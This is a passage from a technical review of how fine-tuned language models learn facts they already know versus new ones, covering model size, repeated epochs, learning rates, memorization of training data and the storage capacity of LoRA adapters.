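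Later studies of memorized text agree with the pretraining result. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025), a model with 1 billion weights needed about 64 exposures to recall substantial stretches of a text word for word, while a model with 3 billion needed about 32 and one with 8 billion about 16. The paper extrapolates to two or three exposures at 70 billion, although continuing the trend from these three figures gives about four.

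*Democratizing AI* (2025) is closer to fine-tuning because it trains finished Llama models further on a set of documents. At 70 billion weights, the models memorized roughly 5% of the documents in a single pass. After six passes, the Llama 2 version had memorized 47% and the Llama 3.1 version 67%. But the 405-billion-weight model memorized more slowly than the 70-billion ones, probably because all the models used the same training settings, which did not suit the largest. Differences between model sizes can easily reflect how well the learning rate suits each size.

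Memorizing a passage also differs from fitting a question and its answer because the model has to get many tokens right in a row, so small differences in per-token accuracy compound. If each token is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the model recites a 50-token passage correctly about 8% of the time. At 99% per token, it does so about 60% of the time. Two models could therefore need very different numbers of exposures to recite a passage even if they learn that Benedict is in Hubbard County at nearly the same speed.

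Fine-tuning studies have found much weaker effects of size. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights on student essays, invented job applications and clinical cases, then tested how well the models had memorized private details from these texts. Size had no consistent effect at the point of early stopping. This counts against assuming that larger models will have memorized more by then, but they may still memorize faster, because they may also reach their stopping point sooner.

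Only Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, report how long models of different sizes take to learn new facts from questions and answers. They used biomedical facts, such as which protein carries a particular drug. Each run trained a model on only the few facts needed to answer one further question, and discarded the run if the model already knew any of them. The learning rate was $2 \times 10^{-5}$ at every size. These are the average numbers of epochs before a model could recall all the facts in its run:

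| Training method and type of question | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | Qwen 2.5, 3B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, linking two facts | 10.9 | 10.9 | 9.8 | 10.4 |
| LoRA, finding a shared answer | 6.3 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, linking two facts | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Full fine-tuning, finding a shared answer | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The larger model was faster in two of the eight comparisons, slower in five and equally fast in one, and no difference exceeded 0.6 epochs. The Llama time rose from 9.8 epochs at 1 billion weights to 10.4 at 3 billion. If the number of exposures had halved over that range, as it did for memorized passages, the time should have dropped to about 5 epochs.

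This is good evidence that the pretraining trend does not carry over automatically, but the test was narrow. The larger model in each pair is only two or three times the size of the smaller one. The full fine-tuning times are also so short that checking once per epoch could miss a real difference. Each run had only a handful of facts, so every fact came up again within a few updates. If larger models are faster mainly because they forget less, this test could hardly have detected that advantage.

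Dai and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 facts at once, where forgetting can matter more. For Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, they report only the final accuracy on these facts, which was at least 98% for all three.

### Which facts a larger model still doesn't know

Size also changes which examples count as unknown. *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026) extracted 27.3% of a pooled body of knowledge from a model with 8 billion weights, 36.9% from one with 70 billion and 39.0% from one with 405 billion. If the 70-billion model knew everything the 8-billion model did, it also knew about 13% of the pooled facts that the smaller model didn't.

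That 13% is unlikely to be a random sample. In the simple networks that Huang and colleagues studied, each task consists of many features, and a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature contributes to that task. They prove that the best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ most useful features, so a wider network adds the next most useful ones. The features still left out are rarer or more intricate. Language models seem similar, since they tend to learn frequently mentioned facts and miss rare ones.

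The facts that leave the unknown group are therefore probably the ones a model would have learned fastest. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found that medical terms with many disease annotations were quicker to learn, even after controlling for latent knowledge. Moving well-documented terms out of the unknown group would raise the average learning time of the rest, even though no individual fact had become harder to learn.

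The size of this shift depends on the subject. Dai and colleagues asked six models 1,000 biomedical questions before training them. The models, which ranged from 1 to 8 billion weights, answered between 3.8% and 4.9% correctly, and the larger ones did no better. For material this obscure, the group of unknown examples hardly changes with model size over this range.

Two other changes are harder to predict. The known group gains facts that the larger model has barely learned, which would lengthen the group's average fitting time, but the larger model also assigns a higher probability to many of the facts already in the group, which would shorten it. A fact that is unknown to both models may also start with a higher probability in the larger one. For example, the probability of the correct answer could rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, and the answer would probably still not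 appear in 170 samples.

### What size does to each measure of the gap

In the formula $T = c + D/g$, a larger model may have a higher gain $g$, and its remaining unknown facts may need more change $D$. The table shows how these effects combine, starting from 2.9 and 11.4 epochs with half an epoch spent on the format. The figures for memorized passages would imply the fourfold increase in $g$ between 1 and 8 billion weights, while the 20% increase in $D$ is an assumption.

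| In the larger model | Time, known | Time, unknown | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.90 | 11.40 | 8.50 | 3.9 |
| Fourfold gain | 1.10 | 3.23 | 2.13 | 2.9 |
| Unknown facts need 20% more change | 2.90 | 13.58 | 10.68 | 4.7 |
| Both | 1.10 | 3.77 | 2.67 | 3.4 |

With both effects, the difference falls by more than two-thirds and the ratio by only about an eighth. The ratio would stay at 3.9 despite the fourfold gain if the remaining unknown facts needed 1.4 times as much change. If $D$ is the distance in log-odds, that means starting from a probability of one in 16,000 instead of one in a thousand, which is plausible. For the difference to stay at 8.5 epochs, they would have to need 3.3 times as much change, which means starting from about one in ten billion. So if size raises the gain substantially, the difference in epochs will almost certainly shrink, but the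 ratio could rise or fall.

The Cox hazard ratio depends only on the order in which the model learns the facts, not on the time between them. Speeding up all the facts by the same factor, or adding the same format time to each, doesn't change that order, so the hazard ratio stays the same. If the unknown facts get harder, more of them come late in the order and the hazard ratio rises. In practice, a higher gain can still affect it. When a model learns many facts in the same epoch, the log no longer shows their order, which usually pulls the estimate towards 1. In a run of fixed length, a faster model also learns some slow facts that a slower model would have left unlearned, so the calculation includes their learning times.

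A study could therefore correctly report both a smaller gap in epochs and a larger hazard ratio from the same set of models. Anyone who uses a fixed cutoff relies on the gap in epochs, which is the measure most affected by a higher gain. This could be a problem in weak-to-strong training, where the student is usually larger than its supervisor.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how the fitting times of known and unknown examples change with size within one family of models, so the claim that size shrinks the gap between them is inferred from pretraining. Gekhman and colleagues and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi each used a single model. *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) compares fine-tuning on known and unknown facts in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but it tests only one size from each family. Kaplan and colleagues come closest, with training curves for known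 and unknown facts in Qwen 2.5 at 1.5 and 7 billion weights, but they compare how much the two models forget and do not give fitting times.

A direct test should use a single family. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) found that larger models memorize more of their pretraining text, but also that the amount varies a good deal between families. Qwen 2.5 would do, at 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights and above. The experiment could run as follows:

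1. Test every model on the same facts, with the same prompts and number of samples. Pick out the facts that all the models know, those that none of them know, and those that only the larger ones know. Add some invented facts.
2. Teach each model the answer format first, using other questions.
3. Fine-tune each model on the same examples in the same order, and record the probability of every training answer at short, regular intervals within each epoch.
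4. Repeat the whole procedure with a learning rate tuned to each size, since a single rate may favour some sizes over others.

Researchers could first take the facts that have the same label in every model and test whether larger models learn them faster. The recorded starting probabilities would show how much of any speed-up comes from starting with higher probabilities. They could then recalculate the gap between known and unknown facts using each model's own labels. Any change from the first result would come from the facts that had moved between groups.

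The experiment should also vary the number of facts, for example from 100 to 10,000, while keeping the batch size fixed, so that more facts means a longer wait between exposures to each one. If larger models learn faster mainly because they forget less, their advantage should be small with 100 facts, as in the short runs by Dai and colleagues, and grow with the number of facts. If they instead learn more from each exposure, the advantage should already appear with 100 facts.

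## Repeated epochs and higher learning rates

Developers often have little choice of model size, but they set the number of epochs and the learning rate for every fine-tuning run. With enough epochs, training accuracy on unknown examples catches up with accuracy on known ones. The effect of the learning rate is less certain because the studies that varied it rarely separated known from unknown examples.

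### Why the gap in training accuracy closes

Once a model has fitted all the known examples, its training accuracy on them is 100%, and more training can only raise its accuracy on the unknown ones. The two accuracies are equal once it has fitted those too. PaLM 2-S fitted both kinds within 50 epochs on every mixture that Gekhman and colleagues tried. A gap remains only if training ends too soon, as in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's 20-epoch run, or if something prevents the model from fitting every example, such as two examples that give different answers to the same question.

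Suppose a model fits 10% of the remaining unknown examples and about 25% of the remaining known ones in each epoch, matching the hazard ratio of 2.72 that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found. The last two columns show how the evidence changes, with likelihood ratios for an example the model has fitted by the end of each epoch and for one it hasn't.

| Epoch | Known, fitted | Unknown, fitted | Gap in accuracy (points) | Likelihood ratio if fitted | Likelihood ratio if not fitted |
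|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 15 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 76% | 41% | 35 | 1.9 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 94% | 65% | 29 | 1.4 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 99.7% | 88% | 12 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0001 |

The accuracy gap between known and unknown examples grows until about epoch 5 and then shrinks. But a fitted example becomes weaker evidence of prior knowledge from the start of training, and by epoch 20 it is almost no evidence. An example that is still unfitted by then is almost certainly unknown, but few are left.

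More epochs don't change the fitting gap itself, because the model fitted each example when it did, however long training continues afterwards. If examples stay fitted, the difference between the average fitting times is the sum of the accuracy gaps over all epochs:

$$\bar{T}_{\text{unknown}} - \bar{T}_{\text{known}} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \left[ A_{\text{known}}(t) - A_{\text{unknown}}(t) \right]$$

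Here $\bar{T}$ is the average epoch in which the model fits an example, and $A(t)$ is the share it has fitted after $t$ epochs. In the table's example the averages are 10 and 4 epochs, so the sum is $10 - 4 = 6$. Epochs after the 50th add almost nothing to it. A researcher who logged every epoch can therefore recover the gap from a long run, but not from the finished model alone.

### Memorization in two or three exposures

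Logging once per epoch is of little use if the model memorizes everything within two or three epochs. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, describe what looked like such a case. They fine-tuned a language model for three epochs on five-option science questions for a Kaggle competition. The training loss dropped suddenly at the end of each epoch, from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to under 0.2, but hardly changed during the second and third epochs.

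The sudden drops in loss at the epoch boundaries suggest that the loss depended on how many times the model had already trained on each question, which was zero in the first epoch, one in the second and two in the third. If the model had been steadily getting better at science questions, its loss would have fallen throughout each epoch. Howard and Whitaker first suspected a bug, but other developers told them they had seen the same curves with their own training code, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

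However, the questions required only a small change to the model. In natural logarithms, the usual unit, losses of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 correspond to probabilities of about 45%, 61% and 82% for the right option. So the model typically gave the right option almost half of the probability before it had trained on the question. SliCK would label nearly all such questions as known, since 170 attempts at a question with five options will almost always include the right one. The approximation $\eta k(1-p)$ implies that an unknown fact with a starting probability of one in a thousand would need roughly seven exposures of this strength to fit.

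Orhan, in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models* (2023), tested memory for whole sentences, which takes more than choosing among five options. After one exposure, a model could recognize a sentence, meaning it could distinguish it from a new one. After three, most models could recall sentences almost perfectly. Recall is closer to fitting because the model has to produce the text. But Orhan chose the learning rate and batch size to maximize memory, so an ordinary fine-tuning run would probably need more than three exposures. Training on new examples also quickly overwrote the memories.

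Ordinary fine-tuning runs are the subject of Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*. They trained several models for up to eight epochs on at most 5,000 samples from standard datasets. They counted a sample as memorized if the model, given 12 to 20 tokens of it, reproduced the next 20 exactly. In both Pythia 1.4B and Pythia 12B, the number of newly memorized samples was already high in the first few epochs, before the models reached their best validation perplexity or task performance. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token.)

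Without any countermeasure, Pythia memorized an average of 12.2% of samples at 2.8 billion weights, 16.0% at 6.9 billion and 21.8% at 12 billion. This is better evidence that size has an effect in fine-tuning than the short runs by Dai and colleagues, because the Pythia models share their pretraining data and differ mainly in size. But these percentages measure how much a model memorized, not how soon, and small differences in per-token accuracy compound over 20 tokens.

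Slack and Al Moubayed also found that memorization builds up before it becomes visible. In the epoch before a model memorized a sample, its output usually matched more of the sample's four- to six-token sequences than it did for samples it never memorized. Recording only whether an answer is right misses this build-up. For short answers, the probability of the training answer would work in place of the count of matching sequences.

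### New facts that overwrite old ones

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found that the model was much slower to learn new facts. They pretrained a small model, with 44 million weights outside its token embeddings, on synthetic biographies that gave each invented person six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. They then fine-tuned it on biographies of new people. In the first few hundred updates, the model rapidly forgot much of what it knew about the original people and learned very little about the new ones, whom it began to learn about only with longer training. It forgot more when there were more new people.

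Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so known and unknown facts differed in their side effects as well as in how quickly the model learned them. Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data eventually helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial loss.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the slow start to the pretrained model's confident wrong predictions about people it had never encountered, which fine-tuning first had to undo. An unknown fact can therefore start further from being learned than it would if the model knew only the possible answers. For example, if an attribute has 300 possible values, a model that knows only the list gives the right one a probability of about one in 300. A model that puts 90% on one wrong value and spreads the rest evenly gives the right one about one in 3,000, which adds 2.3 to a log-odds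 distance of 5.7.

The other reason is that storing new associations corrupts old ones. The attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, changed very little during fine-tuning, and a toy network with one hidden layer and no attention reproduced the main results. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the damage happens mostly in the feed-forward layers, where models of this kind store facts about individuals.

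Gekhman and colleagues' results agree with this. They also trained PaLM 2-S on sets that each contained a single category of example. After 50 epochs the model had fitted every set completely, but its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions depended heavily on which set it had fitted:

| Training set | HighlyKnown test accuracy at early stopping | After 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 98.7% | 98.4% |
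| MaybeKnown | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Even when training accuracy was 100% for every set, HighlyKnown and Unknown examples still had different side effects. Training on the WeaklyKnown set also lowered the model's score by more than 20 points, so large losses were not limited to Unknown examples. The damage seems to depend on how far training had to shift the model's answers, and a weakly known fact may need almost as much change as a new one.

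### Why the studies disagree about speed

Several differences between the tasks could explain why Orhan's models needed only three exposures while Zucchet and colleagues' model had learned little after hundreds of updates.

Learning that looks slow when measured in updates may be fairly quick when measured in exposures. With thousands of people in the training set, a few hundred updates may show the model each person only a handful of times. For instance, if a run has 5,000 new people and each update covers 128 biographies, the model sees an average of fewer than eight biographies per person in 300 updates.

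The tests also measure different abilities. Howard and Whitaker repeated the same questions in the same words, so their model could lower its loss by recognizing the text. Zucchet and colleagues tested their model on wordings it had never been trained on for that person, so it could answer correctly only if it had linked the attribute to the person rather than to a particular sentence. A model may well be able to repeat a sentence after three exposures but need many more to use the fact in it.

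The models also had different training histories. A small network trained only on biographies can store few new associations without disturbing old ones, and Huang and colleagues found that this interference seems to be weaker in larger models. A poorly chosen learning rate is a less likely explanation, since Zucchet and colleagues tuned the rate in their experiments.

The studies agree about forgetting, since Orhan's models and Zucchet and colleagues' model all lost their memories quickly when they trained on new examples. A large change from a single exposure lets a model fit an example quickly, but the next examples can undo that change just as quickly. A model may therefore first get an answer right many epochs before it starts getting it right consistently. A study that measures the time to the first correct answer, as Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's does, will tend to report shorter times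 than one that measures the time until the answer stays correct.

A fine-tuned model may fit even unknown examples within a few epochs if the facts are isolated, have short answers and are repeated in the same words. The gap between fitting known and unknown examples, measured once per epoch, is then at most a few epochs. In the same model, the gap can be far wider with more facts or more varied wording.

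### How many epochs early stopping allows

Early stopping limits the number of epochs, but the limit depends on what else is in the training set. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured memorization of private details throughout training and found that it kept rising until roughly ten times as many epochs as it took to reach the lowest validation loss, then levelled off. In 35 matched experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, stopping at the lowest validation loss left the model assigning secrets from its training data 2.6 times the probability of comparable unseen ones, on average. Longer training raised this ratio to 112.

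They also trained a model on 2,000 examples, a few of which it could only memorize. In most of the examples, the model had to copy contact details out of a job application. In 1% of them, it had to give the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the text. When they trained on those 20 examples alone, validation loss was lowest after one epoch, because there was nothing general to learn. In the mixture, the model kept improving at the copying task for about ten epochs, and it trained on the random numbers in each epoch.

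By the early-stopping point, the mixture had raised the probability of the secrets about 66 times as much as separate training did in a model with 70 million weights, and about 15 times as much in a model with 160 million. Results varied widely between runs, so only the rough size of these figures is reliable. In a related experiment, the effect disappeared in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. These models learned the main task within an epoch or two, so training stopped before they had memorized much.

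In all of Gekhman and colleagues' mixtures, PaLM 2-S had fitted only a small fraction of its unknown examples by early stopping. The favourite-number experiment suggests that this doesn't always happen. If a few unknown examples are mixed with many other examples that take a long time to learn, the model will see the unknown ones many more times before validation loss stops falling.

### Higher learning rates and faster fitting

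Howard and Whitaker's second experiment shows the effect of the learning rate within a single run. They trained for two epochs, and in each they raised the rate over the first 10% of the updates and then lowered it gradually. They kept the examples in the same order, so every question came up again one epoch later. In the second epoch, the model's loss was much lower on questions it had first trained on at a high rate than on questions from the very beginning and end of the first epoch, when the rate had been low.

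Every question had the same interval between exposures, so forgetting over time can't explain the difference. The model also hadn't learned the task yet when it saw the earliest questions, but it had by the time it saw the last ones. So when the learning rate changes, how long an example takes to fit depends partly on its place in the first epoch. A study of the fitting gap should keep the learning rate constant or spread known and unknown examples evenly over the schedule.

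In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared five learning rates by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on 100,000 mathematical problems with worked solutions. At $2 \times 10^{-6}$, the model's accuracy on the training problems was still below 70% after ten epochs. The model memorized the training data faster at $2 \times 10^{-4}$ than at $5 \times 10^{-5}$.

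Lower learning rates mostly delayed memorization. When Ruan and colleagues trained at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for 20 epochs, perplexity on the test solutions rose to 16, similar to its level at $2 \times 10^{-4}$, while test accuracy stayed above 70%. They call this combination of high perplexity and high accuracy over-memorization. The model assigns low probability to the reference solutions for new problems but still reaches the right final answers, often with a different solution.

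They did not divide the problems into known and unknown, and a correct final answer doesn't show that the model has stored anything, because it may have solved the problem. But their two measures roughly separate learning an ability that many examples share from memorizing the wording of particular solutions. Test accuracy rose quickly in the first epoch. The perplexity that signals memorized solutions rose later, but this delay was shorter at higher learning rates. Higher rates therefore shortened the interval between learning the skill and storing the solutions, much as they should shorten the fitting gap.

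The extra memorization hardly affected the usual test score. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, was 75.6% after three epochs and 76.4% after ten, though test perplexity was about 4.5 times as high after ten. On six sets of less similar problems, its average fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. With a harmless opening sentence added to the GSM8K prompts, it averaged 74.1% after three epochs and 72.4% after ten. These losses are small, so a developer who watched only test accuracy would have seen no reason to stop earlier.

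### When a higher rate slows fitting down

Raising the learning rate speeds up memorization only to a point. Tirumala and colleagues trained models of several sizes on WikiText-103 at a range of learning rates and counted the exposures each model needed to memorize 90% of the text. As the rate increased, the number of exposures fell and then rose. It generally varied less with the rate in larger models, and it varied little in models of any size at rates near the one that required the fewest exposures.

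A standard approximation explains the turn. A step of plain gradient descent changes the loss on its batch by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \, \lVert g \rVert^2 \left(1 - \frac{\eta h}{2}\right)$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $h$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the step. At low rates the term in brackets is close to 1, and doubling $\eta$ nearly doubles the progress. Progress is greatest at $\eta = 1/h$. Beyond that the step overshoots, and at $\eta = 2/h$ it achieves nothing. Most language models use an optimizer that rescales each weight's step, so the formula only describes the general shape.

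The earlier formula $T = c + D/g$ treats the gain as always rising with the learning rate, which is true only up to the optimum. Above that rate, the gain falls and the fitting gap could widen again. Developers have other reasons to avoid such high rates. In the fine-tuning runs by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, models predicted held-out data slightly worse as the rate rose to $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and much worse at $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

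The effect of a different learning rate can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. On student essays, a 1-billion-weight model memorized more than smaller models at every learning rate used for all sizes. But when it was trained at $10^{-5}$, it memorized less than a 70-million-weight model trained at $10^{-4}$, and developers might choose rates like these. Someone who compared only those two runs could conclude that larger models memorize more slowly.

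### Whether known examples still come first

A higher learning rate therefore probably shortens the gap, in epochs, between fitting known and unknown examples. The model may still fit known examples first, and Gekhman and colleagues' runs at $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ offer some evidence that it does, since they supported the paper's conclusions.

The published plot from these runs shows test accuracy for different shares of unknown examples, but not how soon the model fitted each category. Its caption calls $10^{-4}$ a "slower" learning rate, though it is ten times the main rate. Either the word or the number is wrong, so the plot may come from the higher rate or the lower one.

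The plot is still indirect evidence about which examples the model fitted first. The pattern resembles the one at the main learning rate, where early stopping protected accuracy more when a larger share of the examples was unknown. If the model had fitted unknown examples as soon as known ones, early stopping should have lost most of that advantage, so the model probably still fitted known examples first. But the gap between the two could have shrunk from many epochs to one or two without changing the pattern in the plot.

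A high learning rate could even delay learning of the examples that are hardest to fit. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks* (2019), Li, Wei and Ma added a small, easily memorized patch to images. A network that started at a low rate memorized the patch immediately, but one that started at a high rate did not memorize it until the rate dropped. If fine-tuning worked the same way, a high initial rate would keep the model from memorizing particular answers while it learned what the examples had in common, and the fitting gap would widen.

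However, that experiment trained image classifiers from scratch, and a visual patch is not much like an isolated fact. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, who cite this line of research, found the opposite in fine-tuned language models. They tested learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$ on essays, job applications and clinical cases, and stopped each run at its lowest validation loss. Memorization of private details rose with the learning rate in 14 of 15 series of runs. They conclude that even if a high rate helps a model learn general patterns, it does not stop the model from storing details specific to each example.

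### Comparing runs at the same training loss

A higher learning rate might lead to more memorization just because it takes the model further in the same time. The runs at higher rates did not last longer, so the number of epochs can't be the reason. On the essays, the 70-million-weight model memorized least at the lowest rate, where it trained for nine to ten epochs, compared with three to five at the higher rates. In one mixture of 20 clinical cases with 2,000 job applications, the model memorized nothing detectable in 129 epochs at a low rate. After only 24 epochs at the ordinary rate, it gave the right diagnoses more than 4,000 times the probability that a reference model did. Each rate was run only once, but the comparison shows that the number of exposures can be a poor guide to how much a model memorizes.

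Larger steps still add up to more training, even over fewer epochs. To remove this difference, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared runs at the same training loss. Two models with the same loss fit their training data equally well on average, even if one took many more updates to reach it.

The clearest results come from the clinical cases. The researchers gave each case an invented patient identifier, such as ZYRA-4927, and trained the model to produce the diagnosis from the case and the identifier together. The model can lower its training loss either by learning to diagnose, which helps with new patients, or by linking each identifier to its diagnosis, which doesn't. To test for the second, the researchers removed the case and checked whether the model could give the diagnosis from the identifier alone.

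Memorization was measured on a scale from 0, where a score cannot distinguish diagnoses in the training set from held-out ones, to 1, where it separates them perfectly. One score was the probability the model gave to the diagnosis. By this measure, the lowest learning rate led to less memorization at every level of training loss and in every run. When training loss was practically zero for all the models, memorization at the lowest and highest rates still differed by 0.3 to 0.4.

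The second score subtracted the log-probability given by a reference model trained on other cases at the same learning rate. This shrank the difference to about 0.1 in a model with 160 million weights and to half that in one with 70 million, where the two higher rates gave indistinguishable results. Much of the effect on the first score was therefore a general rise in confidence that also occurred in the reference model. Less than half, and perhaps as little as an eighth, was specific to the patients in the training set.

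For the essays, the lowest learning rate again produced the least memorization at a given loss. But training loss at that rate never fell below about 1.5, so the comparison covers only the early part of training.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that a large update stores more of an example's details before updates for other examples erase them, while the model learns the general pattern at any learning rate. They did not test this explanation directly, but another of their experiments is consistent with it. When they trained the model on one clinical case per update instead of 16, a single pass produced as much memorization as 70 epochs with batches of 16 at the same learning rate. A single pass over the essays, which are long documents with only a few private details, had much less effect.

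The batch size matters because an update averages over its examples. The learning rate divided by the batch size roughly measures how much each example contributes to an update. This ratio was about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ in Gekhman and colleagues' main experiment and $3 \times 10^{-6}$ in Kaplan and colleagues', about 40 times higher. That may help explain why Kaplan and colleagues' model peaked in fewer epochs than PaLM 2-S, although the models and the optimization also differed.

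The clinical cases don't show how a higher learning rate affects known facts, since the model had no prior knowledge of any identifier. Researchers could adapt the comparison by recording what share of the unknown examples a model has fitted by the time it has fitted, say, 95% of the known ones. In Dang and colleagues' experiment with invented people, the model had fitted about half of the unknown examples after three epochs, when its accuracy on the known people was above 95%. If a higher rate speeds up learning of both groups by the same factor, this share will stay the same, even if the run takes fewer epochs. If the share rises with the learning rate, as the results at matched training loss suggest it might, checking more often during training won't recover the lost difference in learning speed.

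## Training only a small part of the model

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, and developers usually run it at a much higher learning rate. A small adapter has less room for new facts, which should widen the fitting gap, but the higher learning rate should narrow the gap as measured in epochs.

### How a LoRA adapter works

For an input $x$, a LoRA adapter adds a correction to the output of the frozen weight matrix $W$:

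$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r} BAx$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the input's $d_{\text{in}}$ numbers into $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands those into a correction for each of the output's $d_{\text{out}}$ numbers. The factor $\alpha/r$ scales the correction. Together $A$ and $B$ have $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers, compared with $d_{\text{in}} \times d_{\text{out}}$ in $W$.

$B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Rate Matters*), so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The first update changes only $B$, because the gradient for $A$ has $B$ as a factor and is therefore zero. That update can correct the output only in response to the $r$ input features that $A$'s random values pick out. Later updates change both matrices. After training, developers can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$, so the adapted model runs as fast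 as the original.

### Why the gap could widen or narrow

Unrelated facts each need their own change to the model. A small adapter may not have the capacity for them all, or may have to use the same few directions for many facts, so that learning one disturbs another. To fit known examples, the model mostly has to learn the answer format, which is a single change that every example shares. A small adapter should therefore fit known examples about as fast as full fine-tuning does, but fit unknown ones more slowly.

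The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes this pattern. With LoRA, Qwen3-8B easily learned how to format dialogue but learned little about the characters' worlds. At a higher learning rate, it gained more knowledge but also overfitted. The report gives no figures for this comparison.

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) found other signs that LoRA often brings out behaviour a model can already produce. They copied a LoRA-tuned model's internal representations of a prompt into the original model, which then answered in German as the tuned model did. The ability to extract records in a set format did not transfer this way and seemed to depend on the tuned weights.

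LoRA may narrow the gap between known and unknown examples because it uses a higher learning rate. Thinking Machines' *lora primer*, an AI company's guide for developers, puts that rate at about ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. The gap could still be wide if the adapter ran out of capacity, because only the unknown examples need much of it.

### How many facts fit in an adapter

A rank-8 LoRA adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has $8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536$ trainable numbers. Gekhman and colleagues trained on 6,142 examples. If all of them were unknown and each answer took 15 bits, enough to pick one answer out of about 33,000, the adapter would have to store about 92,000 bits, or 1.4 bits per trainable number.

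Most estimates of how much a network can store, including about 2 bits per weight for factual knowledge and 3.6 for random data, come from training models from scratch. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters directly by training them to memorize sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from a list of 2,048. Each sequence contains 704 bits of information that a model can't predict beforehand, so if the trained model can encode the sequence in fewer bits, the reduction must come from memorization.

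In a model with 2.2 million weights, their adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable number, compared with 3.95 under full fine-tuning. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per trainable number, and the amount was still rising when training ended. The table assumes 2 bits per trainable number, the low end of these ranges, for several adapters, and uses the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B for the last two.

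| Adapter | Trainable numbers | Room, in bits | Room compared with 92,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 8,192 | 16,000 | 0.2 times |
| Rank 8, one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix | 65,536 | 131,000 | 1.4 times |
| Rank 1, all feed-forward matrices | 1.8 million | 3.5 million | 38 times |
| Rank 64, all attention and feed-forward matrices | 168 million | 336 million | 3,600 times |

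The single rank-8 adapter may or may not have room for all 6,142 answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the matrices of that shape are in the attention layers, where adapters seem to store less. On the smaller Qwen model, Tan and colleagues measured 0.53 bits per trainable number for attention adapters and 2.27 for feed-forward adapters of about the same size. At 0.53 bits, the rank-8 adapter would hold only about 2,300 of the answers. But attention adapters on the 2.2-million-weight model stored 2.03 bits per trainable number, so how much they store varies considerably between models.

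Adapters also learn more slowly before they are full. Tan and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter on 800, 1,600 or 3,200 random sequences, which is about 1, 2 or 4 bits per trainable parameter. After an average of 160 exposures to each sequence, the adapter had stored 98%, 86% and 48% of the data, respectively. The larger sets also had more updates between exposures to the same sequence, so forgetting may explain some of the difference.

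Capacity should therefore limit memorization when developers adapt only one or two matrices at a low rank, or when the training set contains long texts or millions of facts. An adapter that covers every layer should have enough capacity to memorize a few thousand short answers, since even the rank-1 feed-forward adapter in the table would need to store only 0.05 bits per trainable number.

The 15-bit estimate could be too low for facts about which the model is confidently wrong. Before training, Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 1,068 bits to encode a typical 704-bit random sequence, because it predicted the sequence as if it were ordinary text. Training had to undo those predictions before the model could store anything measurable. But even if every answer took 150 bits, the rank-1 feed-forward adapter would still have nearly four times the capacity needed.

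### New facts in small adapters

Experiments with real facts suggest that small adapters can hold thousands of them. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* trained a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward matrices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using sets of 1 to 3,000 facts that the model didn't know. After ten epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, it had learned all the facts in the set of 500 and 98% of those in the set of 3,000.

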